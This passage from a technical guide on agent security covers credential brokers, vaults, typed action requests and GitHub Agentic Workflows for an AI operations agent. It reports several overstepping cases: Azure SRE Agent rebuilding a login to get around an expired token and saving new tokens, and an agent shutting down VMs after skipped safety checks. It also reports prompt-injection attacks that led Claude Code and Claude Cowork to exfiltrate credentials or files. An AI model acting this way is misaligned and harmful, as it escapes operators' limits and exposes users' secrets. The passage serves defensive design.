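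Sorting tools into classes takes more judgement than a table shows. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI model's help. Of the 148 tools he rated, only 75 kept their draft rating, and 67 of the others moved to a stricter class. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, and a team can settle those questions only for its own systems.

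Teams also have to decide how finely to divide operations. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. "Change the firewall" is probably too coarse. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) would let software block a suspicious traffic source without asking if the block expires automatically. The shop could let a rule approve temporary blocks and still require a person to approve opening anything.

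### Backups, firewall rules, permissions and audit records

Apart from such exceptions, changes to these four things usually belong in the two strictest classes, because other safeguards depend on them.

Backups make many other mistakes reversible. The shop can repair a bad purge with a few hours of work if it has backups, but otherwise the damage is permanent. An agent that can delete backups can therefore change whether it should be allowed to request other operations on the list.

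Opening a firewall exposes whatever is behind it. An engineer can close it again in seconds but cannot get back data that has already leaked. A mistaken firewall rule can also lock engineers out of the server they need to repair.

An agent that can change permissions can grant itself any operation the team has withheld, which makes the classification pointless. Deleting audit records does no immediate damage to the service, but it removes the evidence people would use to discover and reconstruct what else happened. That also makes the records an attractive target for anyone planting instructions in the agent's input.

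Waghmare and Sufi classify changes to access and credentials as hard to recover from and would ask a person every time. Ghanem lists several decisions that people should always make themselves, including disabling a control and changing the limits on what a machine may do alone.

### What the cyber agencies and OWASP recommend

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, written by six national cyber agencies in five countries. The agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

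The agencies also recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies' examples of such actions are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and they would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Organisations should give agents little access at first and widen it in stages.

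Taken literally, the advice about low-risk tasks rules out the shop's agent, because an orders database is sensitive and not low-risk. But the agencies also give detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, and such actions would rarely come up if everyone kept to low-risk tasks. The two could be reconciled by letting the agent do only low-risk things by itself, such as reading metrics, and leaving the rest to people. That is a generous reading, and a shop that lets an agent request changes to its orders database has probably gone further than the agencies recommend.

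They also ask organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work. A simple script can enlarge a volume whenever it is more than 90% full, without a language model. The model is more useful for finding out what is writing 6 GB an hour.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced its first list for agents in December 2025, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list introduced the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and least agency also limits how much it may do without asking. For example, the shop's agent satisfies least privilege if it can get one volume enlarged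 and nothing else, but least agency also covers whether it may do so at three in the morning with nobody watching.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends giving the model as few tools as possible, giving each tool as few functions as possible, and avoiding open-ended tools such as one that runs shell commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that permissions should be tied to the current task, not to the agent's lasting identity. On that view, the shop's agent should lose the ability to request a larger volume once the incident is over.

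### The case for direct access

These restrictions make agents less useful. The gap between 552 outcomes and 76 in Chen and colleagues' count gives a rough idea of how much an agent can lose when its shell is removed. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the same trade-off in security work, where more autonomy increases speed and coverage, while tighter bounds limit the blast radius "at the cost of adaptability".

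Adaptability matters most when a fault is new, because a list of permitted operations covers only the repairs that somebody thought of. Suppose the shop's disk is filling because a program still has an enormous deleted log file open. The operating system can't reclaim the space until the program closes the file, so the program should be restarted, but the shop's list doesn't include that operation. An engineer with a shell could fix the problem in minutes. But finding the cause mostly requires read access, which the shop can grant quite widely, and the model can then tell the engineer on call what to restart. If the fault comes back, the team can add the restart to the list.

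Speed is a better argument in some outages than in others. The shop has 6 hours 40 minutes, which is plenty of time to wake someone, but a disk with ten minutes left might not allow that. For urgent cases, Ghanem proposes an "action envelope": an accountable person decides in advance which reversible actions the machine may take at speed, and within what bounds, and people audit them afterwards. Ghanem also argues that asking people to approve a constant stream of actions makes them complacent, so auditing a sample of well-bounded actions can catch more mistakes. This is a good reason to replace personal approval with a rule for routine operations, but it doesn't justify giving the model a shell, which has no such bounds.

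Direct access makes much more sense in a disposable test environment. An agent there can try ten repairs and break the system nine times, and the team learns something from each. An unrestricted shell is defensible if all of these conditions hold:

- The team can rebuild the environment from a written description, and nobody depends on anything in it.
- An inventory from inside the process finds no production credentials and no network route to production. Calling the environment "staging" is not enough, as PocketOS discovered.
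- The data is synthetic, or the team has removed anything sensitive. Rebuilding a server does not undo a leak.
- The agent can connect only to outside addresses that the team has approved.
- Someone can stop the agent at any time, and the environment has a spending limit and an expiry date.
- Anything the agent produces there goes through the usual checks before it reaches production.

Ghanem sets similar conditions for letting a model run attacks against a copy of a system without approval for each step. The model may attack only the copy, it must have no outbound network access, and someone must have the authority to halt it.

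A production system fails the first of these conditions by definition. If a fault there needs a command that isn't on the list, an engineer can still read the model's suggestion and run it from their own account. This is slower, and it works only if the engineer, unlike Grigorev with `terraform destroy`, understands the command well enough.

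## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

The shop's engineers have listed the operations their agent may request, but the agent can bypass any such list while the cloud token and database password they found in their inventory still work.

Besides deleting the two credentials from the agent's machine, the engineers have to revoke the token at the cloud provider and change the database password, because copies may survive in a log, a backup or an old conversation. Then they have to decide where to keep the replacements.

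### Four places to keep a credential

The worst place for a credential is the prompt. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* describes a developer who writes a notification tool whose schema has a field for the server key. The model has to fill in that field, so the developer puts the key in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. A manipulated agent can then reveal the key in a reply, without using any tool. Telling the model never to reveal the key does not reliably prevent this. The key can also spread without an attack. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages among the places where copies accumulate.

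Auth0's remedy is to have the tool's code read the key from an environment variable after the model has chosen the action. This works if the model cannot inspect the process's environment variables, but an operations agent with a shell can. On Linux, one command that prints `/proc/self/environ` puts every inherited variable into the conversation.

Storing credentials in files is no safer. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the file where Amazon's command-line client keeps its credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Other programs on the machine can read such files too. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026)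 describes malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, that used AI tools already installed on developers' machines to search for secrets. They collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines in 2025.

A safer arrangement puts only a meaningless placeholder in the sandbox's environment variable. The agent's programs send the placeholder as if it were the key, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. If a manipulated agent prints the variable, it gets only the placeholder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker (*Manage credentials*) all document versions of this, and *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes one for Google's Gemini.

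The agent still writes the request, so it can send anything the key permits to any host on the credential's approved list. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends keeping that list short. It also recommends substituting the key only in request headers, since agents often assemble the body of a request from material they are working on. Some programs don't work with placeholders. Amazon's clients, for example, compute a signature from the secret, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid.

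The agent has the least control when it does not write the authenticated request. The credential sits in a vault, an encrypted store for secrets, and a credential broker retrieves it. The agent names an operation and its arguments, and the broker builds the call. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes its broker as a "constrained request constructor" rather than a general proxy. The paper compares CapSeal with two set-ups that gave the agent an API key directly. In tests with prompts designed to extract the key, both of these set-ups leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request.

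| Where the credential sits | What a manipulated agent can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The credential | Disclose it in a reply, for anyone to use anywhere |
| Environment variable or file in the sandbox | The credential, with one command | Use it for anything it permits, and copy it out if the network allows |
| Placeholder replaced at the network boundary | A meaningless string | Send any request the credential permits to an approved host |
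| Vault behind a broker | The broker's replies | Request the operations the broker offers, with arguments that pass its checks |

### Reading the disk metrics through a broker

In the constructed example, the shop's engineers create a new cloud credential that can only read disk metrics. They store it in a vault and run a broker on a machine that the agent's account cannot log in to. When an alert later shows that the orders volume is 92% full, the agent starts investigating.

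1. **Session identity.** The alert opens a session, and the broker records which operations and volumes that session covers. The agent cannot establish its identity just by giving a name. CapSeal, for example, asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection.
2. **Request.** The model asks for `read_disk_metrics` on the volume `orders-db` for the past hour, and the harness passes this to the broker.
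3. **Lookup.** The broker finds which vault entry serves this operation in this session.
4. **Scope check.** The broker confirms that the session is still active and that it covers this operation, volume and time range. CapSeal also checks a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so that nobody can capture a request and send it again. If a check fails, the broker stops before using the credential.
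5. **Credential attached.** The broker retrieves the read-only token, builds the web request and sends it to the cloud provider's metrics service.
6. **Response cleaned.** The service returns the readings along with headers and account details. The broker keeps the readings, discards the rest and masks the token if the service has repeated it.
7. **Entry logged.** The broker records the session, operation, volume, time and result in the audit ledger.

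The model receives three numbers: the volume's capacity (500 GB), the amount of data on it an hour ago (454 GB), and the amount now (460 GB). From these it can calculate that the disk will be full in 6 hours 40 minutes at the current rate.

| Boundary | What crosses | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model to broker, through the harness | Operation, volume, time range and session identity | No credential exists on this side |
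| Broker to metrics service | A metrics request with the read-only token | The agent's conversation |
| Metrics service to broker | Readings, headers and account details | Everything the token cannot read |
| Broker to model | The volume's size and two readings | Token, headers and account details |
| Broker to audit ledger | Session, operation, volume, time and result | The token |

Suppose a line planted in a log leads the model to request that the backups be deleted. The request fails because the broker offers no such operation and has no credential that would permit one. The model could still misreport the readings to an engineer. Enlarging the volume requires a different credential, which the executor holds.

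### Short-lived tokens, workload identity and delegated permission

The broker has to prove its identity to the vault. If it does so with a password in a file, the organization still has a stored credential to protect, now on another machine.

Workload identity avoids that stored password. The platform that runs a program verifies the program's identity and issues it temporary credentials. *Managed Agent Platforms* (Levi, 2026) describes Google's version, in which each agent has a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Google ties access tokens to the certificate, so a stolen token does not work outside the agent's environment. Workload identity suits software that runs unattended in a cloud, such as the shop's broker. Ganesan points out that it is poorly suited to developers' laptops and does not provide for a human approver.

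The identity should belong to the broker, not the sandbox. Cloud machines commonly offer temporary credentials at a fixed internal address, and any process that can reach that address can request them. Kenney and colleagues tried such addresses from inside a sandbox and got no response, which is the right result.

Short-lived tokens are worth using wherever a service can issue them, because a stolen copy soon stops working. They do little to prevent damage from a fast mistake. The deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds, so a token that expired after 15 minutes would still have been valid throughout.

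An agent may also try to work around a credential's expiry. During an early test of Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's operations agent, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to disk for reuse. Microsoft has since moved the harness and all credential handling out of the agent's sandbox. Programs in the sandbox now receive a single-use handle that is valid for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A proxy outside the sandbox exchanges the handle for a real credential.

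Delegated user permission suits an agent that acts for a particular person. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, a broker can exchange a user's token for one with narrower permissions that identifies both the user and the agent. An engineer who cannot read customers' orders cannot read them through the agent either.

Credentials are harder to control when agents pass work to other agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues a new token at each handover. The token is short-lived, works only for the agent that receives it, and can lose permissions but never gain them. Four kinds of attack, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent, succeeded against the default set-up, but the broker blocked them all.

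The shop could use delegated permission for questions that engineers ask the agent during the day. It makes less sense for an alert at three in the morning, when there is no user to act for. Delegation can also give an agent too much access, since a senior engineer may be allowed to delete the database the agent is supposed to diagnose. The delegated token should cover only the task. Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and suspects the answer is a mixture.

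### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic released Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts agents for customers, as a public beta in April 2026. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company abandoned its first design, which put the harness, the session's history and the code Claude wrote in a single container, an isolated package in which programs run. This design was simple to build and made editing files easy, but when a container failed, the session was lost. To diagnose a stuck session, an engineer had to open a shell inside a container that often held customer data. Customers who wanted Claude to work in their private cloud networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

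The single container also held both the credentials and the code Claude wrote. To expose the credentials, an injected instruction "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", and an attacker who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions.

Anthropic moved the harness and the session history out of the container. The harness calls the container like any other tool, by sending it a name and an input and getting text back. If the container fails, Claude receives a tool error and can request a new container. If the harness fails, another harness reads the session history and continues the session.

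For git, the service uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then sets up the copy so that the agent can push and pull without handling the token. Anthropic's article says the service wires the token into "the local git remote", which could mean that it sits in a settings file the agent can open. *Managed Agents*, a copy of a reference file for developers, states more clearly that the token is added to a request only after the request leaves the sandbox, and that code inside cannot read the token.

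Other tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. Anthropic keeps the OAuth tokens for these tools in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy uses a token tied to the session to find the right credential, then makes the call. Even the harness never receives the credential. To propose a code change on GitHub, an agent pushes the change through git, then opens the pull request through an MCP tool. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how the company later extended the vault to command-line programs by adding placeholders.

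Anthropic calls giving tokens in the sandbox fewer permissions "an obvious mitigation" but objects that this relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, which becomes less safe as models improve. Haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* gives an example. An agent had a GitHub token restricted to two repositories, but it could still open an issue in a third because GitHub lets any authenticated user open issues in public repositories. Anyone can read a public issue, so a manipulated agent could have used one to leak data. This is a good argument for hiding even narrow tokens, but not for giving hidden tokens broad permissions.

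The new design also made the service faster. Under the old one, every session had to wait for a container to start, even if it never ran code. Anthropic reports that time to first token, the wait between accepting work and producing the first piece of a reply, fell by roughly 60% at the median and over 90% at the 95th percentile. This improvement came from skipping or postponing container start-up, not from hiding credentials, so a team whose harness already runs outside the container should not expect it.

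Pluto Security (2026) examined the beta from inside a sandbox. It found no vault secrets and could not get around the network proxy, but it did find a readable token for the proxy. The proxy rejected the token when Pluto tried it from another container. However, the token listed every host the sandbox could contact, including six that Pluto had not configured, and an attacker could use such a list to choose a route out of the sandbox. Mounted files and ordinary environment variables were also readable, so the vault protects only what developers put in it. By default, the agent had unrestricted network access and could use all eight built-in tools without asking.

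A second review, hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, found that anyone with a key to a company's workspace could start a session with any vault in it. For example, Bob could choose Alice's vault and have an agent read her Notion documents without seeing her token. The vault also could not narrow a token's permissions. If Alice's Slack token could both read and post messages, so could any agent that used it. hi120ki recommends giving only administrators direct access to the workspace, and has published an interface through which other users can register only their own credentials.

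### Theft and misuse

Bob never steals Alice's token, but he can still do nearly everything it would have allowed him to do. Pluto describes the vault as reducing an attacker's options from "steal any token" to "misuse existing tool permissions".

Keeping credentials behind a broker considerably reduces what an attacker can do. A thief can use a stolen token long after the agent's session has ended and outside the operator's logs. Someone who manipulates an agent behind a broker can use only the operations the broker offers, and only while the session lasts. The broker records each call, and an engineer can end the attack by closing the session.

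An agent can also do serious damage with access it legitimately holds. Microsoft told its operations agent to shut down virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent went ahead with the shutdown because it recalled an earlier case in which doing so had been safe. Hiding the credential would have made no difference, because the agent had legitimate access and no attacker was involved. Preventing this requires the policy gate to check the particular action.

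The published tests provide much more evidence about theft than about misuse. Jin and colleagues also tried to make agents use their credentials on forbidden hosts or for forbidden commands. Every attempt failed, both with CapSeal and in the two comparison set-ups, so the experiment does not show that the broker reduces misuse.

Kenney and colleagues tested a vault sold by their own company, Corvic. They ran 16 probes, such as searching the sandbox for keys and sending requests to websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and all 16 had the expected secure outcome. They then scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they describe the product's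 approach as "necessary rather than sufficient".

Signing services have the same limitation. Docker can let a sandbox use the host machine's SSH keys, which engineers use to log in to remote servers. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot copy the keys. A manipulated agent could still log in to any server that accepts those keys and that the network rules let it reach. CapSeal instead has the broker run the remote command, on a specified server and from an approved template.

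### Leaks around the broker and attacks on it

A broker hides the credential that it adds to a request, but the reply may contain other secrets. For example, a command that describes a cloud resource can return a password in its normal output. Microsoft's agent once found a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. This left the secret in two places where nobody would think to replace it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it.

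Filters can miss credentials in a service's replies. For one kind of stored secret, Docker's proxy checks replies for the value it inserted and three common encodings of it, but Docker warns that the proxy can miss a secret that a service has split across several fields. A program may also exchange its key for a temporary session token, which Anthropic's vault does not hide when it comes back. For logs, Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorisation headers, cookies and signed links while keeping the connection name and the decision.

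An agent that finds a forgotten token can bypass a broker. PocketOS's agent found one in an unrelated file. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user could read, and in project folders. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. Even tools meant to protect credentials may write them to disk. For example, on Linux machines without a system keychain, Docker stores secrets in a file protected only by file permissions.

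OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from a vault neither revokes the token at the service that issued it nor stops a running session. In an emergency, engineers should first revoke the token with that service.

A proxy has to check both where a request is going and whose credential it carries. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own API. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's address was on its list. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any request to its API that did not carry the session's own token.

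A broker also gathers valuable credentials in one place. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. The code searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud credentials and SSH keys, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*. The Python package index withdrew both versions about three hours later. Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon* notes that LiteLLM's official container image and cloud service were not affected because they used fixed, safe versions of their dependencies.

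Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their broker is a high-value target and that an attacker with administrator access to its machine could defeat it. They suggest running it in a hardware-protected area of the processor, though their prototype does not. Anthropic's experience is a reason to avoid building too much from scratch, because its standard isolation software held up and the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself.

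One well-guarded broker is still easier to defend than dozens of forgotten files, provided that it holds no more than it needs. If the shop had moved its old cloud token into the vault, anyone who broke into the broker could have deleted the backups. With the new credential, an intruder could read disk metrics. To maintain this limit, the shop should store the executor's credential for enlarging volumes in a separate vault that the metrics broker cannot open.

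## Replacing the shell and raw APIs with defined requests

The shop's agent can now read its disk metrics and very little else. It has calculated that the orders volume will be full in 6 hours 40 minutes, and it needs a way to request a bigger one. Letting the model write a shell command is a poor way to do this in a production system, even if a program checks the command's text before running it, because the text doesn't reliably show what the command will do. Coding agents commonly work this way, and it would take the engineers the least work.

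### Why commands are hard to judge in advance

Many different commands can have the same effect. The standard delete command can remove a file, but so can an option of some other utility or a short script in any language installed on the machine. A list of forbidden commands covers only the ones its author thought of, which is roughly why Hardy doubted that forbidding file names would have saved the billing file.

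The same command can also have different effects. The state file determines what `terraform destroy` deletes, which is how Grigorev lost his course platform. The result of a command can also depend on the current folder, variable values, filesystem links and installed program versions, none of which an inspector can check by reading only the command.

Even if the inspector has all this information, it and the shell interpret the text separately. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) describes how the inspector approves one interpretation of a command and the shell runs another.

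Inspecting commands more carefully helps up to a point. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker that confirms that a command's syntax is valid, the program exists and it accepts the options given. This catches slips, but it does not judge whether the command is the right one, and Althoubi assumes that nobody is trying to get around it. *CARE* (2026) settles clear cases with fixed rules and sends "underdetermined" commands to a language model, so a model again decides what runs in the hardest cases.

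Li's remedy, ShellPlan, accepts only a strict subset of the shell's language. It translates each command once into a typed plan, checks the plan against a description of what each program may do, and then runs it without a shell. The plan is close to a predefined request with parameters to fill in. An operations team that knows which repairs it wants can define those requests directly instead of starting from shell commands.

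Raw infrastructure APIs are easier to inspect than shell commands because each call names an operation and has typed fields. But that structure did not stop the `volumeDelete` request at PocketOS, which was well formed. An infrastructure API exposes nearly everything the provider can do, and the team needs far fewer operations.

### The fields of an action request

At 03:00 the shop's agent submits this request:

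```json
{
  "operation": "enlarge_volume",
  "target": "orders-db",
  "arguments": { "new_size_gb": 700 },
  "expected_state": { "size_gb": 500, "min_used_gb": 450 },
  "reason": "The volume is 92% full and grew by 6 GB in the past hour, so it will be full at about 09:40. At 700 GB it would have 240 GB free, or 40 hours at this rate.",
  "expires_at": "2026-11-10T04:00:00Z"
}
```

The request is only data, and submitting it does nothing to the volume. Each field has a job.

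- `operation` is one name from a closed list that the engineers wrote. Each name stands for a procedure that the executor already has. Enlarging a cloud disk, for example, often does not let the database use the new space until someone extends the file system too. The shop's procedure includes both steps, so the model cannot forget the second. If the model asks for `delete_backups`, there is no such procedure to run.
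- `target` identifies exactly one thing. Names are risky here if two things can share one. When Althoubi tested code edits that identified a function by its name, about one in eight changed a different function with the same name. The shop keeps a table that links `orders-db` to the cloud provider's permanent identifier for the production volume. The field does not accept patterns such as "every volume that is nearly full".
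- `arguments` have types and units, so `new_size_gb` has to be a whole number. It is also a final size and not an increase. If a network fault leads the executor to send "set the size to 700 GB" twice, the second attempt changes nothing. Sending "add 200 GB" twice would produce a 900 GB volume that the shop could not easily shrink.
- `expected_state` records the facts that the request depends on, and the executor compares them with the live volume just before acting. If an engineer has already enlarged the volume to 600 GB, or has freed a lot of space, the request fails and the agent has to look again. The request gives a minimum for the used space because an exact figure would be out of date within minutes.
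- `reason` is for the people who review the request or investigate it later. The gate should not treat it as evidence, since the model wrote it and planted text may have influenced the model.
- `expires_at` stops an old request from taking effect. If someone finds this one in a queue the next afternoon and approves it, nothing should happen.

Teams are probably most likely to leave out the expected state field, because requests work without it unless something changes before they run. Althoubi's experiments with code edits show that an edit such as "replace lines 40 to 52" changes the wrong lines if somebody has added a line above them, and the tool still reports success. A shift of one line corrupted nearly every file in the test. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced fails if that text has changed or moved too far, and the agent can try again.

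The harness or broker, rather than the model, should add the session's identity and the time of submission to the record, because a manipulated model could falsify both.

### Single operations, plans and pull requests

A request for a single operation, such as `enlarge_volume` or `restart_service`, is the easiest kind to check because a program can identify the one thing that will change. But each request covers only one step. Moving a database to a new server might take a dozen operations, and each could look reasonable on its own even if the order was wrong.

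A closed list no longer limits what the agent can do if it includes `run_command` with one argument that can be any text. Each request still has an operation and a target, and the gate can still log it, but the agent can request any shell command. `run_sql` and `call_api` allow similarly broad access to a database and a cloud account. Teams will be tempted to add such operations when the list lacks something the agent needs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a better approach in the company's own system, where agents can always report a missing tool and people can then decide whether to add one. The system's list of operations for Jira, an issue tracker, has four entries and leaves out arbitrary calls to Jira's API.

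The executor can also reintroduce the shell by accident. If it builds a command line by pasting in the model's arguments, the shell may treat part of a service name as another command. The executor should pass each argument to the program as a separate value.

A declarative plan describes the result the team wants and leaves software to work out the steps. With Terraform, the model would change one number from 500 to 700 in the written description of the shop's infrastructure. Terraform would then list the planned changes, with nothing to add, one resource to change and nothing to destroy. An engineer or a program can read the list before any changes are made, and Terraform can save a plan and later apply that same plan. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* calls this separation "plan/apply with approval gates".

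Plans can cover a hundred related resources in the right order, which would be impractical with individual requests. They are awkward for actions that leave the description unchanged, such as restarting a stuck service. A bad plan can also do a lot of damage. Terraform cannot change some settings on an existing resource, so a one-word edit may make it delete the resource and create a new one, which for a database can mean losing the data. The plan lists the replacement, but someone has to notice it before the plan runs.

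A plan also depends on its state file. Grigorev thought he was deleting duplicates, so he might still have approved a plan that listed his course platform. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made, which is a form of expected state. But it may not detect manual changes to the real resource.

Separate software, not the agent, should run the planning step, because state files often contain passwords and a Terraform description can include steps that run shell commands. The software should reject any description that contains such steps.

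A pull request is a proposed change to the files in a repository. Colleagues can comment on it, automated tests can run against it, and once somebody merges it, separate deployment software applies the new files to production. It is the natural form for code changes, and GitHub recommends it for code its agents write. A pull request can propose changes to anything the repository controls, including program logic, firewall rules and alert thresholds.

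That breadth makes it hard to check. A reviewer sees changed text and has to predict its effect, as with a command. Git reports a conflict if two people edit the same lines, but it does not detect whether the live volume has changed. Tests often run the proposed code before anyone has read it, so they must not hold production credentials. If the repository also contains the files that define the deployment process, an agent that can change them can acquire the deployment software's permissions.

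Pull requests are also slow when a person has to merge them. If the shop's agent opened one at 03:00, it might wait until somebody woke up. GitHub has an experimental operation that merges a pull request automatically after policy checks. A team that uses it still gets the history and the tests, but a change may be merged without anyone having read it.

A single operation fits the shop's volume best because the change is small, urgent and easy to state. But if Terraform also manages the volume, Terraform's description will still list the size as 500 GB after the executor has enlarged the disk to 700 GB. The next Terraform plan will then include shrinking the disk, which Terraform does with some cloud providers by deleting it and creating a smaller one. The executor therefore has to update the description as well, or the shop has to keep the volume's size out of Terraform.

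### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies many of these ideas. It builds on Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs for software projects, such as tests. It adds jobs in which an AI agent sorts new issues (bug reports and tasks), investigates failed tests or drafts documentation. It became generally available on 28 October 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

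GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a system designed on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and to abuse the channels it may legitimately use. An ordinary Actions job would give it plenty of opportunity, because every process in the job can read the job's keys.

Suppose a project's maintainers want an agent to look through test logs and report memory leaks. They allow it to create at most three issues per run.

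1. The maintainers write their instructions in plain English, along with settings that list the permitted operations. A compiler turns these into a series of jobs and fixes the permissions of each before the agent starts.
2. The agent runs in a container with a token that can only read from GitHub. The key for the model provider sits in a proxy, and the keys for outside tools sit in a gateway. Both are in containers of their own. A firewall restricts which websites the agent can contact.
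3. When the agent finds a leak, it calls `create_issue` with a title, a description and some labels. A small server checks the fields against a schema and adds the request to a file. No issue appears on GitHub yet.
4. After the agent has finished, a detection job examines the file for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds a threat, the run stops there.
5. Another job, which has permission to write issues, reads the file, checks the number of requests, cleans the text and creates the issues.

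In GitHub's sample workflow, the agent's job can only read code, the detection job has no permissions, and the job that posts a comment can write to issues. The agent therefore never holds the permission needed to carry out its request. GitHub says this setup adds one extra job.

The limits on type and number are crude, but software can enforce them without understanding the agent's goal. If the maintainers list no operations, the agent can create one issue per run and otherwise only report on its own progress or on what it lacks. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the whole batch to fail if the agent asks for four issues when the limit is three. The content checks remove secrets and links to unapproved websites, among other things. They run before the write job contacts GitHub, so a request that fails them has no effect.

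The specification also limits the agent's choice of target. By default, an agent triggered by a new issue can comment only on that issue. The maintainers can name a different one, or use a wildcard setting that lets the agent choose. They can also set conditions, such as allowing the agent to close an issue only if it already has the label "automated".

*Safe Outputs* guards against the confused deputy problem in file attachments. An agent can attach a file to an issue by giving its path. If the privileged write job opened that path, a manipulated agent could name a file that only that job can read. Instead, an unprivileged server on the agent's side reads the file and puts its contents in the request, so the write job never opens a path the agent supplied.

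The detection job is a weaker safeguard than the others because it may well miss what the agent missed. It uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. But it can only block requests, so an attacker who gets past it can still do only what the write jobs permit.

Maintainers can also work outside the design by giving the agent direct write permission or adding custom jobs that process its output. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover either. A custom job that ran text from the agent would do the same thing as `run_command`.

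Limiting what an agent can write does not limit what it can read. In July 2026, while the system was still in preview, researchers at the security company Noma showed that a stranger could extract data from private repositories by posting one crafted issue in a public repository (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. An agent needs an extra token to read other private repositories, but once it has one, it can publish what it finds in a single permitted comment. The October release added isolation for workflows that span several repositories.

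The design transfers only in part to operations work. Most actions that GitHub's agents can request are low-risk, and a mistaken comment does far less harm than a mistaken purge. GitHub advises teams to keep deployments in conventional, deterministic workflows. GitHub also holds every write until the agent has finished, and the agent receives only an identifier confirming that the server has recorded its request. That delay is acceptable for bug reports needed by morning, but an agent repairing a server often has to see whether the first step worked before it can choose the second. The shop's executor therefore has to act during the session and return a result.

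### When the work needs a shell

GitHub concedes that "zero-secret agents require a fundamental trade-off between security and utility." An agent that fixes code has to compile and test it, which takes a shell and many of the programs on the machine. Reinstalling these inside a sealed container would have duplicated existing setup work and required opening the firewall to more websites. GitHub instead gave the agent read-only access to the machine's own programs and files, except for a few places where it can write, including the home and temporary directories. Empty folders cover selected locations.

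Operations work needs a shell too, mostly for diagnosis. Finding out what is writing 6 GB an hour to the orders volume might take a script that nobody has written yet, which no closed list of requests could include. The usual compromise is to let the model run arbitrary commands in a sandbox where they can do little harm.

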